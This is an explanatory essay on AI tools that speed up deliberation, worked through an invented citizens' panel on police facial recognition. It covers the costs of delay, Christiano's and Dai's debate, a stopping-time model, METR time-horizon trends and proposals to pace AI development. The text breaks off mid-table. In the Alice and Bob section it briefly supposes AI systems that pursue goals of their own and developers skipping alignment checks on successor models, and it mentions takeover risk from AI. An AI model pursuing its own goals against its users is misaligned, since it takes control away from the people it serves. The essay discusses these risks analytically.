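# Using AI to speed up human deliberation and cut the cost of delay

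## What it means to speed up deliberation without replacing it

Deliberation is deciding what to believe, want or do by weighing evidence and reasons, alone or with others. People often have to decide before they have finished deliberating, because a vote is due or a competitor may act first. Since the early 2020s, researchers in computer science, political theory and AI policy have proposed AI tools that would shorten deliberation by gathering evidence, asking useful questions, giving advice or drafting compromises. These proposals are part of a wider effort called AI for epistemics, which aims to use AI to improve how people find out what is true and decide what to do.

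A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce a reasoned answer to almost any policy question within a minute. A person who simply adopts that answer saves nearly all the time deliberation would take, but does almost none of the thinking. To tell whether people have deliberated faster or skipped deliberation, we have to look at what they still do themselves, which is easiest to see in a particular case.

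### A citizens' panel with one weekend

Suppose a government is drafting a law on live facial recognition. According to the British government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, the technology films people as they pass a camera and compares their faces with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The government drafting the law draws fifty citizens by lot and asks them whether the police should use the technology in public places and, if so, on what conditions. The panel has one weekend, about twelve hours of meetings, before ministers settle the text.

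The panel is invented, but Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, consulted the public on the same question for ten weeks from December 2025. Its reply, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), promised a new law and an independent oversight body. The evidence such a panel would hear is of mixed quality. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in about six months, and cites a police figure of a 10.5% fall in crime there from the previous year. Campaigners would tell the panel about surveillance of people not suspected of any crime, and researchers would describe algorithms that make more mistakes with Black women's faces.

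A real panel has done something similar at a slower pace. *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) describes how the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, brought together 50 members of the public from the Bristol and Manchester areas for 60 hours of workshops. The members questioned police strategists, technology developers, regulators and campaigners, then wrote recommendations calling for fuller legislation, an independent oversight body and minimum standards for biometric technology. Few governments in a hurry will wait the eighteen months between the start of planning in September 2019 and the report in March 2021, a period that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

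### Deliberation and reflective endorsement

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for group deliberation: people give reasons for what they want the group to do, they listen to one another attentively and respectfully, and they reach a shared decision. In a wider sense, deliberation also includes a person thinking alone, which the political theorist Robert Goodin called "deliberation within". A good deal of a panel's work is of this kind, since a panellist who listens to a police officer for half an hour usually spends most of that time arguing with herself.

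An opinion poll records people's views without requiring respondents to hear the other side first. For example, POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports a 2025 Home Office survey in which 64% of the public supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) contrasts such polls with the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced to fix this problem. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a questionnaire, learns about the topic, discusses it in small groups and answers again. The second set of answers estimates what the whole public would think if it had the same chance to consider the matter.

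Reflective endorsement means that a person still approves of a view or decision after thinking and learning more about it. A panellist might arrive in favour of the cameras because they catch wanted men. Over the weekend she learns who can be put on a watchlist, how often the software is wrong and what happens to people the police stop by mistake. By Sunday she may still favour the cameras, or she may want a judge to approve each use. Either way, she holds that view after considering facts she didn't know when she arrived. Further information could still change her mind, so endorsement is a matter of degree. An endorsed view can also be wrong. *Design Sketches* (2026), a set of designs for AI decision aids from the research group Forethought, concedes that people can make endorsed decisions that are bad for the world.

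### Predicting the verdict or helping people reach it

A government that wants to know what its citizens would conclude after reflecting on an issue can use AI to try to predict their conclusion, or it can help them reflect and then ask what they think.

Prediction is attractive when time is short. Chwalisz and colleagues describe platforms that build a synthetic population from behavioural data and query it for the opinions a real public would hold, without convening anyone. The technique has some empirical support. Revel and Pénigaud cite work in which a language model, given the transcript of a several-hour interview, modelled the interviewee's behaviour with 85% accuracy. At that level of accuracy, a ministry could consult a simulated public on every clause of every bill.

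But an interview records a person as she was before the deliberation. To predict her view afterwards, the model must also predict which evidence would persuade her and what the other forty-nine participants would say to her. Developers could test such forecasts against panels that really met. A good record would be some reason to trust the model, but a weaker one on new questions with new facts, where governments most want advice.

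A deeper problem is that a group may have no single verdict to predict, and better data would not change that. Revel and Pénigaud give a voting example that fits the panel well. Suppose seven panellists are choosing among three options: free use by the police, use only with a judge's warrant, and a ban.

| Panellists | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Free use | Warrant | Ban |
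| 2 | Warrant | Ban | Free use |
| 1 | Ban | Warrant | Free use |

If the panel counts first choices, free use wins with four votes out of seven. If each panellist instead gives two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third (the Borda count), the warrant wins with 9 points, against 8 for free use and 4 for the ban. Even if a machine predicted all seven rankings correctly, somebody would still have to choose the rule. A human panel needs a rule too, but its members can argue about which one to use, or rewrite the options until most of them can accept one. With a machine prediction, the developer has chosen the rule before anyone uses the system.

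Chwalisz and colleagues also object that a synthetic population learns nothing, and that using one leaves no citizen better able to deliberate. How much this matters depends on what the panel is for. A minister who wants advice that citizens will recognise as their own has more reason to care than one who only wants a forecast of public reaction.

Revel and Pénigaud's own proposal, the AI Reflector, is one of the tools that help people deliberate. People first write open-ended answers in private, while a language model prompts them to reflect and can supply testimonies, arguments or contrary facts. The model then writes a synthesis of everyone's considered answers, including the disagreements that rewording can't resolve. Citizens "reflectively endorse or reject" the result. Revel and Pénigaud want people to use the synthesis as a compass that suggests directions, and they oppose using it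 to make binding decisions. They acknowledge that participants never argue face to face, that it is hard to inspect how the model turns fifty answers into one text, and that people may come to rely on the model while forming their opinions.

The compass also gives prediction a modest role. If, on Saturday morning, the organisers show the panel a forecast of its own verdict and invite it to disagree, the panel has one more thing to think about. If the ministry accepts the forecast and cancels the weekend, it has substituted the forecast for the panel. Substitution happens when a tool's conclusion replaces one the person would have had to reason out.

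### Six degrees of AI involvement

Nearly all these tools run on language models. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and then train it on human approval. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from their choices to score how much people would like any given answer, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but whether the police should scan a shopping street is not that kind of problem, so human approval still influences how models answer it. What people approve of at a glance can differ from what is true, and from what they would endorse after thinking about it for a weekend.

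A panel could use AI to fetch evidence, ask questions, make recommendations, draft a shared position, speak for an absent person, or predict the final verdict. These uses are roughly in order of how much of the panel's work the AI takes over, from least to most.

AI would gather the evidence for the panel's briefing. Forethought sketches a "deep briefing" system that first asks what the decision is and what matters to the user, then looks for precedents and works out who has a stake. It writes a short brief with a confidence level on each point and gives more detail on request. The panellists would still decide which facts matter and how to weigh an arrest against a wrongful stop, but they would not see what the system left out unless they looked for it.

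A reflection aid asks questions and leaves the answers to the person. It might ask a panellist who supports the cameras how a name gets onto the watchlist, and whether she knows this or assumes it. Chwalisz and colleagues describe a Japanese tool called Cartographer. After an expert has spoken, assembly members each use it alone to set out what they think and what they do not yet understand. The members at each table then review the results together on a large screen before they start talking. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot of this type on three topics, including live facial recognition, in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. With a reflection aid, the panellists do all the reasoning, although the choice of question influences what they think about.

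When the tool makes a recommendation, it gives the panellists a conclusion, such as allowing the cameras but restricting watchlists to people wanted for serious crimes. The panellists still have to examine the reasons and decide whether to accept, amend or refuse it. But they can accept it without doing so, and without anyone noticing. Researchers call it cognitive surrender when people take an AI's output as their own answer with little or no scrutiny.

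An AI mediator drafts a shared position from participants' views. The best-known example, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, writes candidate group statements for participants to rank and criticise. Participants still supply the opinions, object to the draft and vote on the revision, but they no longer look for common ground themselves. Chwalisz and colleagues think this loss is easy to underestimate. They report that practitioners describe a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work when organisers feed transcripts to a model and hand the summary back as "what you said".

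Suppose a panellist has to work on Sunday. An AI representative, an agent that gives opinions and votes for someone who is absent, could take her place using her Saturday notes. She supplied its starting views and could ratify or disown its vote on Monday. But she has not heard Sunday's arguments, so if the agent changes its position in response to them, the change is a guess about what she would have thought.

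When the system predicts the final verdict, the fifty citizens do nothing, and the ministry judges only whether to believe the forecast. Revel and Pénigaud recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a supercomputer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country.

These uses are not ranked by danger. A briefing that omits the research on racial bias may do more to determine the panel's answer than a draft statement that forty people have criticized in detail. Chwalisz and colleagues sort uses of AI by what people lose when a machine takes over a task. Participants lose almost nothing when it transcribes or translates. They lose some practice when it writes a first-pass summary, though the time saved may be worth it. When it makes sense of what the group has heard on their behalf, they lose the activity that made the process a deliberation.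 Chwalisz and colleagues leave open the case where a tool produces a better recommendation, for reasons the participants understand, that the participants could not have produced themselves.

### Whether the conclusion is still the person's own

Philosophers don't agree on how to tell whether people own a conclusion they reached with an AI tool or the tool has replaced their deliberation. Four working tests help in interpreting the evidence on these tools: whether people can state the reasons for the conclusion, whether they could have rejected the tool's suggestion, whether they would notice a bad argument, and whether they can revise the conclusion later.

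Stating the reasons means being able to explain and apply them, not just repeat them. A panellist who wants watchlists restricted to serious crimes should be able to tell a sceptical neighbour why, and to say what the restriction would mean for a shoplifter or a missing child. She need not have thought of the idea herself. People often take good ideas from experts and friends, and requiring originality would disqualify most human opinions along with the AI-assisted ones. The weakness of the test is that a person can recite fluent reasons supplied by an AI tool without having weighed them.

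It also matters whether a participant could realistically have rejected the tool's draft. A "reject" button is not enough if the draft arrives ten minutes before the vote and everyone else has accepted it. Experimenters can test this fairly directly by having the tool make a suggestion that conflicts with what participants have said they care about, then counting how many reject it. High agreement with the tool's good suggestions is weak evidence of deliberation, since people who accept suggestions without thinking would agree with them too.

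The Croydon figures show how a panellist might notice a bad argument. Suppose the tool recommends cameras across the country because crime in Croydon fell by 10.5%. The Home Office's announcement gives no figure for similar areas without cameras, so crime might have fallen anyway. The same announcement reports that police used the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested 7 of them for breaching their orders or notification rules. A tool that presented this as 86 offences prevented would be wrong, and an alert panellist would ask about the other 79. Whether stopping those 79 was sensible monitoring or an intrusion is a question of values, so she is entitled to disagree with the tool about it even when its arithmetic is right.

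Panels without AI can fail these tests too. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the organisers of citizens' assemblies choose the experts and set the pace, and that assemblies tend to accept someone else's framing of the question. It is therefore fair to compare a panel using an AI tool with the same panel working the same twelve hours without it, not with an ideal panel that has unlimited time.

People's ability to revise a decision later depends on what they retain from making it. Chwalisz and colleagues borrow a distinction from the complexity scientist David Krakauer between tools that leave people with a skill after the tool is gone, as training on an abacus does for arithmetic, and tools whose removal leaves people less capable than before. Suppose that a year after the panel disbands, an independent test finds that the cameras' software misidentifies Black women more often than other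 people. A panellist who remembers accepting the cameras on the assumption that they were equally accurate for everyone would know at once which part of her advice had failed, while one who remembers only the AI tool's conclusion would have to ask the tool.

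## What delay costs and how much of it AI can remove

If the fifty panellists had a month instead of a weekend, they could question more witnesses and try out their draft on people who disagree with it. Ministers won't give them the month because people lose something while the decision waits. The cost of delay is how much they lose per day, month or year. How much of that loss an AI tool can remove depends on where the loss comes from and how much of the work only the panellists can do.

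### Where the losses come from

Some delays simply postpone a benefit. In the early 2000s, the rule for allocating donated kidneys in the United States considered a patient's time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a transplant was expected to bring. Critics asked whether the rule was unfair to older people, overlooked medical urgency or served some demographic groups worse than others. Everyone affected could speak at public consultations, and many rounds of feedback led to a new formula that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, and the scholar David Robinson credits it with better health for more people and a fairer allocation of organs. The process took 20 years. If Robinson is right about the result, patients on the list had a worse system in the meantime, and the reform came too late for those who died waiting.

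Delay can also let rivals get ahead, depending on how fast they move. A company that spends three months checking a product loses no ground to a competitor that spends the same time checking its own, but it may lose the market to one that skips the check. An agreement among competitors to wait can prevent this loss without anyone thinking faster, and a tool that they all use may not reduce it at all.

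Finally, events may settle a question while people are still discussing it. British police were already using live facial recognition when the Home Office opened its ten-week consultation. With each month of use, more people support the cameras and police make more arrests with them, so a panel that reports late is advising on whether to take them away. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, so his own industry sets the speed he is describing. Losses of this kind can come all at once, on the day of a vote or when someone does something irreversible.

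Waiting also sometimes saves money and prevents mistakes. If an independent test of the cameras' accuracy is due in six weeks, a panel that reports in two weeks will miss useful evidence. An estimate of the cost of delay should therefore subtract the value of anything learned by waiting.

### Alice, Bob and the competition between them

Paul Christiano, an American researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human approval, argued in a 2021 essay for "decoupling" deliberation from competition. He uses "competition" to mean such things as making money, running political campaigns, racing to build infrastructure and fighting wars. He expects AI to make all of these faster and more complicated, and he fears that people will have no room left to work out what they want.

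In his example, Alice and Bob, who might be people, companies or countries, disagree about what the future should be like and compete for the influence to shape it. If Alice stops to think, Bob gets ahead, and by the time she knows what she wants, she may have little power to achieve it. If she keeps competing, she starts adopting ideas because they win supporters, and handing decisions to whichever AI is available first, before she has any reason to trust its judgement over her own.

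Alice and Bob could agree to pause. Christiano calls this a tall order, because they would have to halt fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. A pause would also change the balance of power by making AI and weapons less valuable to whoever is ahead in them, and whoever is ahead would resist it.

Christiano prefers that Alice and Bob let AI systems compete on their behalf. While Alice thinks, her AI would earn money, protect her and preserve her share of influence. Once she has made up her mind, it would use that influence as she directs. As AI systems come to do nearly all the competing, Alice's own efforts matter so little that she loses almost nothing by leaving the competition to her AI. She still thinks at her old speed, but she no longer loses influence to Bob by taking time to think.

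The plan relies on aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its user wants. If the most competitive AI systems pursue goals of their own, Alice's best move is to give power to a machine that will end up competing with her. Even an aligned AI may be at a disadvantage. Suppose that each time Alice's AI designs a more capable successor, it has to check that the successor will still serve her. A rival AI whose owner doesn't much care about the successor's goals can skip the check and upgrade sooner. Caution then still slows Alice down, because her AI has to wait even if she doesn't.

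Or Alice and Bob could think faster, which most tools in this field would help them do. Christiano is wary of haste, but his own example shows that speed would be most valuable early on, when neither party knows who will win and both have reason to promise that the winner will treat the loser with respect. Once the result is clear, the winner has much less reason to agree. If they talk at a comfortable pace while the competition accelerates, they miss the chance for good. If they rush out a detailed settlement, they may end up far from the kind of deliberation they would have chosen. Christiano suggests a minimal deal, which he admits is strange, in which both agree either not to look at the result of the contest until they have negotiated something better, or to divide the winnings later according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed beforehand.

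In the discussion below the essay, he gave a best guess that fits this picture, though he did not think it especially likely. People would first reach some agreements quickly, so that nobody suffers badly for being slow, and many would then take years or decades over the larger questions. On that view, AI tools need to speed up a few urgent decisions, mainly those about how to protect time for the rest.

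### What bad deliberation might lose

Time to think is only worth protecting if people use it well. Christiano's main critic in that discussion was Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about how people and machines might reason badly about values. Dai asked whether human deliberation has progressed this far only because of competition. He argued that modern standards of evidence and argument came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely because the societies that used them conquered others, or others copied them to avoid conquest or catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, standards might decay, and nobody knows how to prevent that.

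Dai thought people would probably lose well over 50% of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate correctly. Christiano guessed they would lose 10% through "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and a further 10% through "hard" ones. He thought competition might prevent about half of the easy failures but few of the hard ones. The easy failure that worried him most was people using AI to make a mistaken view permanent, so he favoured limits on some kinds of binding commitment.

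When another reader asked about settling space, Christiano estimated that each year of delay would lose around a billionth of the total value, because journeys between stars take so long. At that rate, reducing the loss from bad deliberation by a single percentage point would justify waiting ten million years. These are guesses, and the loss is this small only for a civilisation that has already made itself safe from its own rivalries. Christiano said he was far more worried about destructive technologies that will require strong cooperation long before anyone leaves the solar system.

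The gap between 20% and more than 50% reflects a disagreement about whether people recover from bad ideas. Christiano saw little historical evidence of permanent decline among secure and prosperous societies. Dai agreed that direct evidence about the far future is hard to get, but he believed standards of reasoning were already slipping. He described local policy debates in which people judged arguments by the speaker's race and sex, and acquaintances he had thought sensible who were certain that someone had stolen an American election by hacking voting machines. He suggested that people hold beliefs partly to show others what sort of person they are, much as they choose clothes, so those standards can drift as fashions do. Groups that drifted too far from reality used to lose out to competitors. If AI systems take over the competing, nothing obvious replaces that check, and people also lose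 some of their current motives for arguing well, such as status and career.

Christiano accepted part of this. He described competition as a sanity check on deliberation and found it frightening to give up, since a perfectly protected community could keep reasoning badly forever without losing its resources. He hoped people could keep some harmless forms of competition, such as countries trying to be the best place to live. He also conceded that persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition, so they can't be completely separated. Neither man offered data that could settle how large the loss is. Dai's argument does show that every proposal to buy people more time assumes their conclusions improve as they keep thinking.

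### The hours only people can supply

Human-bound time is the time people in a deliberation spend on work that only they can do, such as reading, thinking and talking. It limits how much any tool can speed up the deliberation. For example, a tool can quickly read and summarise a thousand pages of evidence, but a panellist still has to understand the summary.

The invented panel shows how tight the limit is, using figures made up for illustration. Suppose the job takes 40 hours to do properly, of which 28 go to gathering evidence and drafting text and 12 are human-bound. If AI does the evidence and drafting 20 times faster, those 28 hours shrink to 1.4. The total falls to 13.4 hours, which is about three times faster and nearly short enough for the weekend.

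| Speed of evidence and drafting | Total hours | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 times faster | 17.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 times faster | 13.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 times faster | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| Instant | 12.0 | 3.3 |

Even an instant tool could make the whole process at most 40/12, or about 3.3, times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. When one part of a job gets faster, the part that stays the same soon takes up most of the time. Speeding up the tool's part of the work 100 times instead of 20 saves the panel about 67 more minutes, which the organisers could also save by running the meetings a little better.

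The division between 28 and 12 hours is also less clear than the calculation suggests, because someone has to check the machine's evidence. If the panellists spend four hours doing so, the total rises to 17.4 hours and the gain falls to 2.3 times. Faster drafting helps only as far as people can keep up with the drafts. The Habermas Machine writes a group statement in seconds, while human mediators take several minutes, but the participants still need to read it and decide whether they agree. An AI representative could remove some human-bound hours, but only by deliberating in a panellist's place.

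The panel could also spend the saved time on more deliberation. If it keeps its 40 hours and the AI's share of the work takes 1.4, the members have 38.6 hours for reading, thinking and talking, more than three times as many as before. For a question such as who belongs on a police watchlist, that may be a better use of the saved time than finishing early. Christiano believes that the moral changes people have most reason to trust come from many people thinking and talking, gradually adjusting their norms and raising new generations. He would not want to compress that process into a weekend, even if it were possible.

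Deliberation takes up only part of the time needed to reach a decision. The Citizens' Biometrics Council spread 60 hours of workshops over eighteen months, so most of the elapsed time went on other things. The 20 years of kidney reform must also have included long periods without deliberation. Tools that help organisers recruit members, find dates and circulate drafts might shorten such projects more than a cleverer adviser would, without reducing the hours people need to deliberate.

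### When to stop thinking

A panel that can think three times faster could stop sooner, or it could reach a better decision by the same date. A simple model, again the author's own illustration, shows how to choose. Let *V* be the value of the best decision the panel could ever reach, compared with deciding at once. After *t* days of thought the panel has gained *V*(1 − e^(−*kt*)), where *k* measures how quickly thinking improves the decision. The early days help a lot and later days help less. Each day of delay costs *c*, so the net value after *t* days is

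*V*(1 − e^(−*kt*)) − *ct*.

The panel should stop when another day's thinking would gain exactly as much as it costs. The gain per day at time *t* is *kV*e^(−*kt*), and setting this equal to *c* gives the best stopping time:

*t* = ln(*kV*/*c*) / *k*.

With *V* = 100, *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 2, each day of thinking closes roughly a tenth of the gap between the panel's current decision and the best one. On the first day, the panel gains about 10 from thinking and loses 2 to delay. By day 16 the daily gain has fallen to 2, the same as the daily loss, so the panel should stop. It has then gained 80 from thinking and lost 32.2 to delay, for a net value of 47.8. The other rows below change the speed of thought, the daily cost of delay or both.

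| Speed of thought (*k*) | Daily cost (*c*) | Best day to stop | Gained by thinking | Lost to delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 16.1 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 9.0 | 93.3 | 18.1 | 75.3 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 5.4 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 3.1 | 60.0 | 36.7 | 23.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3.7 | 66.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

If a tool triples the speed of thought and nothing else changes, the panel finishes a week earlier with a better decision, and the net value rises to 75.3. If the daily cost of delay also triples, the net value returns to 47.8, the same as with no tool. At the best stopping time, the net value depends on the speed of thought, *k*, and the daily cost of delay, *c*, only through their ratio, so the panel is better off only if *k* grows by a larger factor than *c*. If thought becomes three times as fast but delay becomes six times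 as costly, the panel does worse than it did with no tool.

When the daily cost of delay is 10, unaided thinking is never worth starting, because even the first hour loses as much as it gains. If a tool makes thinking three times as fast, 3.7 days of deliberation are worth the delay. Such a tool may therefore matter most to people who would otherwise not deliberate at all, such as officials who must respond to an emergency within the week.

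Which row applies depends on the source of the cost of delay. Kidney patients lose the same amount each year whether or not AI exists, so faster deliberation about kidneys would be almost entirely a gain. In a race between companies that all use the same AI, the daily cost of delay is likely to rise along with the speed of thought. With a fixed deadline, the panel doesn't have to choose when to stop. If it must stop after two days, tripling the speed of thought raises the value of its decision from 18 to 45.

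The model leaves out Dai's worry that people can talk themselves into a bad idea. Its curve only goes up, but these people can be worse off on day ten than on day two, and a tool that speeds up their deliberation would make them worse off sooner.

### The present pace, and proposals to slow it

AI is now one of the things that make delay harmful. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by more than half during a ten-week consultation and 32-fold over eighteen months, the length of the Citizens' Biometrics Council.

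The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. We can also infer little from time horizons about how fast society changes, because a model that can do longer programming tasks does not make the police buy cameras any sooner.

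They may still be a fair guide to whether deliberation can keep up with events, because AI is improving unevenly. METR also gave models work that calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training on problems with checkable answers helps with software and mathematics much more than with choosing a direction for research. If that continues, AI will speed up engineering, and so raise the cost of delay, before it speeds up the weighing of reasons. In the meantime, AI can gather evidence for a panel without being a good judge of arguments, but the panel will remain in one of the less favourable rows of the table.

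Net value depends on the ratio of the speed of thought to the cost of delay, so halving the cost does as much good as doubling the speed. Some people in the industry now want to reduce the cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time when models were too weak to teach researchers much about their dangers. Today's models can, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He also lists more time for public deliberation as a benefit.

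Amodei worries about AI that helps build its own successors. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. In November, Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model (one that advances the state of the art) to improve the next. Anthropic will start with 14 days, though. The Straits Times interprets the gap as a sign of pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors.

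Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build it first and the world would lose AI's benefits. The risk from rivals and the postponed benefits are both costs of delay. He proposes legislation so that the limit on the pace of AI development would bind his competitors too.

Waiting periods gain less time than they seem to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. They found that a 60-day wait before each new AI model is used for research would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days in total. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using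 the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The result depends on one forecasting model of an uncertain process, but the estimated delay from a 60-day rule is well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the whole approach is too timid. He earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says the 14-day offer is like slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum delay that might begin at 10 days and rise to 90, during which a company could use a new model only for safety testing. The same post mentions a much stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, to let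 only models trained at least nine months earlier help with AI research. That would deal with the weakness Gould and Bostock identified, because the older model would no longer be almost as good as the new one.

A fortnight is long enough for a panel to prepare, meet for a weekend and write up its conclusions. A consultation like the Home Office's takes 70 days, so it would fit into the 90-day wait at the top of Amodei's range but not the 60-day wait at the bottom. Either group would also need evidence to consider. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A citizens' panel on the pace of AI would have had to work without that evidence, however much time it had and however good its tools were.

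## Finding and checking evidence faster

Gathering evidence and drafting text took 28 of the invented panel's 40 hours, so AI could save the most time there. The panel benefits only if it can rely on what the AI finds. If checking takes as many hours as the AI saves on searching, the panellists are no better off, and if they skip the checking, they may vote on a false figure.

### The case for starting early

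In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues for using AI to help people form accurate beliefs. He expects AI will eventually do most of the work of finding facts, making forecasts and passing information on, so what people believe will depend heavily on how well it does this. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because very few powerful people want a takeover but many underestimate the danger. His estimate of the probability of a takeover would more than halve if people had reasonable beliefs about that danger.

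Society can already agree on some questions where the evidence is overwhelming, but producing that much evidence takes more skilled work than most questions get. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) suggests that AI could do this work for much harder topics, which could help settle arguments about them. Researchers can also control what an AI model has read, which is far more difficult with people, so they can repeatedly test a method of investigation on questions whose answers the model has never seen.

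Finnveden gives three reasons not to wait a few years for stronger AI to do all this better. The first is that nobody knows whether AI will give good advice before or after it causes the problems people need advice about. METR's finding that models handle software much better than philosophical arguments supports that worry somewhat. The second is that institutions need years to earn a reputation. The third is that people may find it easier to agree on a method before they know which side its results will favour. For example, police and campaigners might both accept a procedure for testing the cameras' software today, but neither would accept it after seeing a result they disliked. Finnveden considers these arguments for urgency less solid than the argument that good beliefs matter, and an early agreement could still break down when the results arrive.

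### Understanding the world and building technology

Finnveden wants AI to get better at understanding the world faster than it gets better at building things. He counts work such as forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy as understanding, and programming, robotics, and research on AI or biology as building. He suspects, but isn't confident, that this would be safer, because new technology can cause accidents or help someone make a biological weapon, and better understanding might prevent both.

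His proposal makes sense only if people can speed up one without the other. Finnveden thinks they can, to a degree, because the two kinds of work call for different methods. An engineer usually finds out quickly whether a design works and can often model it with precise mathematics. Someone advising on police cameras has to combine crime statistics, law and public opinion, correct for political bias, and perhaps wait years to learn whether the advice was good. Methods that help with the second kind of work may do little for the first. The separation is imperfect, though, because a system that could forecast which experiments will succeed would also be very useful to a robotics company.

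Finnveden also advises against work that others will soon make obsolete. The "bitter lesson" of AI research is that methods using more computing power tend to overtake those that rely on human expertise. Somebody who spends a year writing detailed rules for analysing policy may find that the next general model does better without them. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to build AI agents that can work on long tasks, so he sees little point in a small charity doing the same. He prefers projects such as having AI write and mark thousands of forecasting questions, or experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when answers are hard to verify.

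Results from forecasting partly support the advice. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that include some of its own very simple bots, each using one fixed set of instructions. The best of them came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, as other competitors learned to build better systems around the same models. Specialised engineering therefore helps, but the advantage doesn't last long. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

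### What becomes scarce when AI builds the tools

Two years ago, weak models were the main obstacle to useful tools of this kind. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the larger obstacle now is a lack of development work, since today's models could support several tools that nobody has built. As AI does more of the design, programming and testing, that obstacle should shrink too, and other things will limit the tools.

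An organisation that can afford the computing power to run thousands of AI researchers could build a good evidence tool quickly, and one that can't may fall behind. Because anyone with enough money can buy computing power, this could remove an advantage responsible organisations have now. Building a good tool for tracking misinformation takes editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of both.

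The second scarce input is adoption. When many people use a tool, others trust it and start using it too, so a mediocre tool that arrives first may be hard to displace. Forethought calls this trust lock-in.

Ground truth, an independent way of telling whether an answer was right, may be the hardest to supply. AI became good at programming partly because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Forecasts also turn out right or wrong. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a philosophical distinction clarifies a question or only makes the reader feel better about it. Human judges can fill the gap, but their time gets relatively more expensive as AI does everything else. A tool trained on what they find convincing could also mislead people without anyone noticing.

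The panel's questions fall on both sides of this line. Engineers can measure how often the cameras' software confuses two faces, but measurement can't settle who should be on the watchlist. An automated developer could keep improving a tool for the first question by checking it against known answers. It could judge a tool for the second question only by whether people approved of it.

Forethought recommends collecting examples of good human judgement now, because people won't produce them any faster as AI improves. It also suggests that well-meaning organisations with little money should test other people's tools instead of building their own, since testing costs less and gives richer companies a reason to behave well.

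### One question through a briefing

Suppose a panellist asks on Saturday morning how often the cameras pick out the wrong person, and whether this happens more to Black women. A deep-briefing system of the kind Forethought has sketched would gather context from the organisers and their papers, analyse the question and write a short brief. It would look for precedents, interested parties, weak points in each option and missing information, and consider how much power each party has and what each policy might lead to. The panellists could then ask it to redo the analysis with different assumptions.

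| Step | What the system does with her question | How an error could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Learns what the panel must decide | The organisers mention wrongful arrests, so the system ignores people whom police stop and then release |
| Search | Looks for tests of the software and records of its use | It finds a test of an older version |
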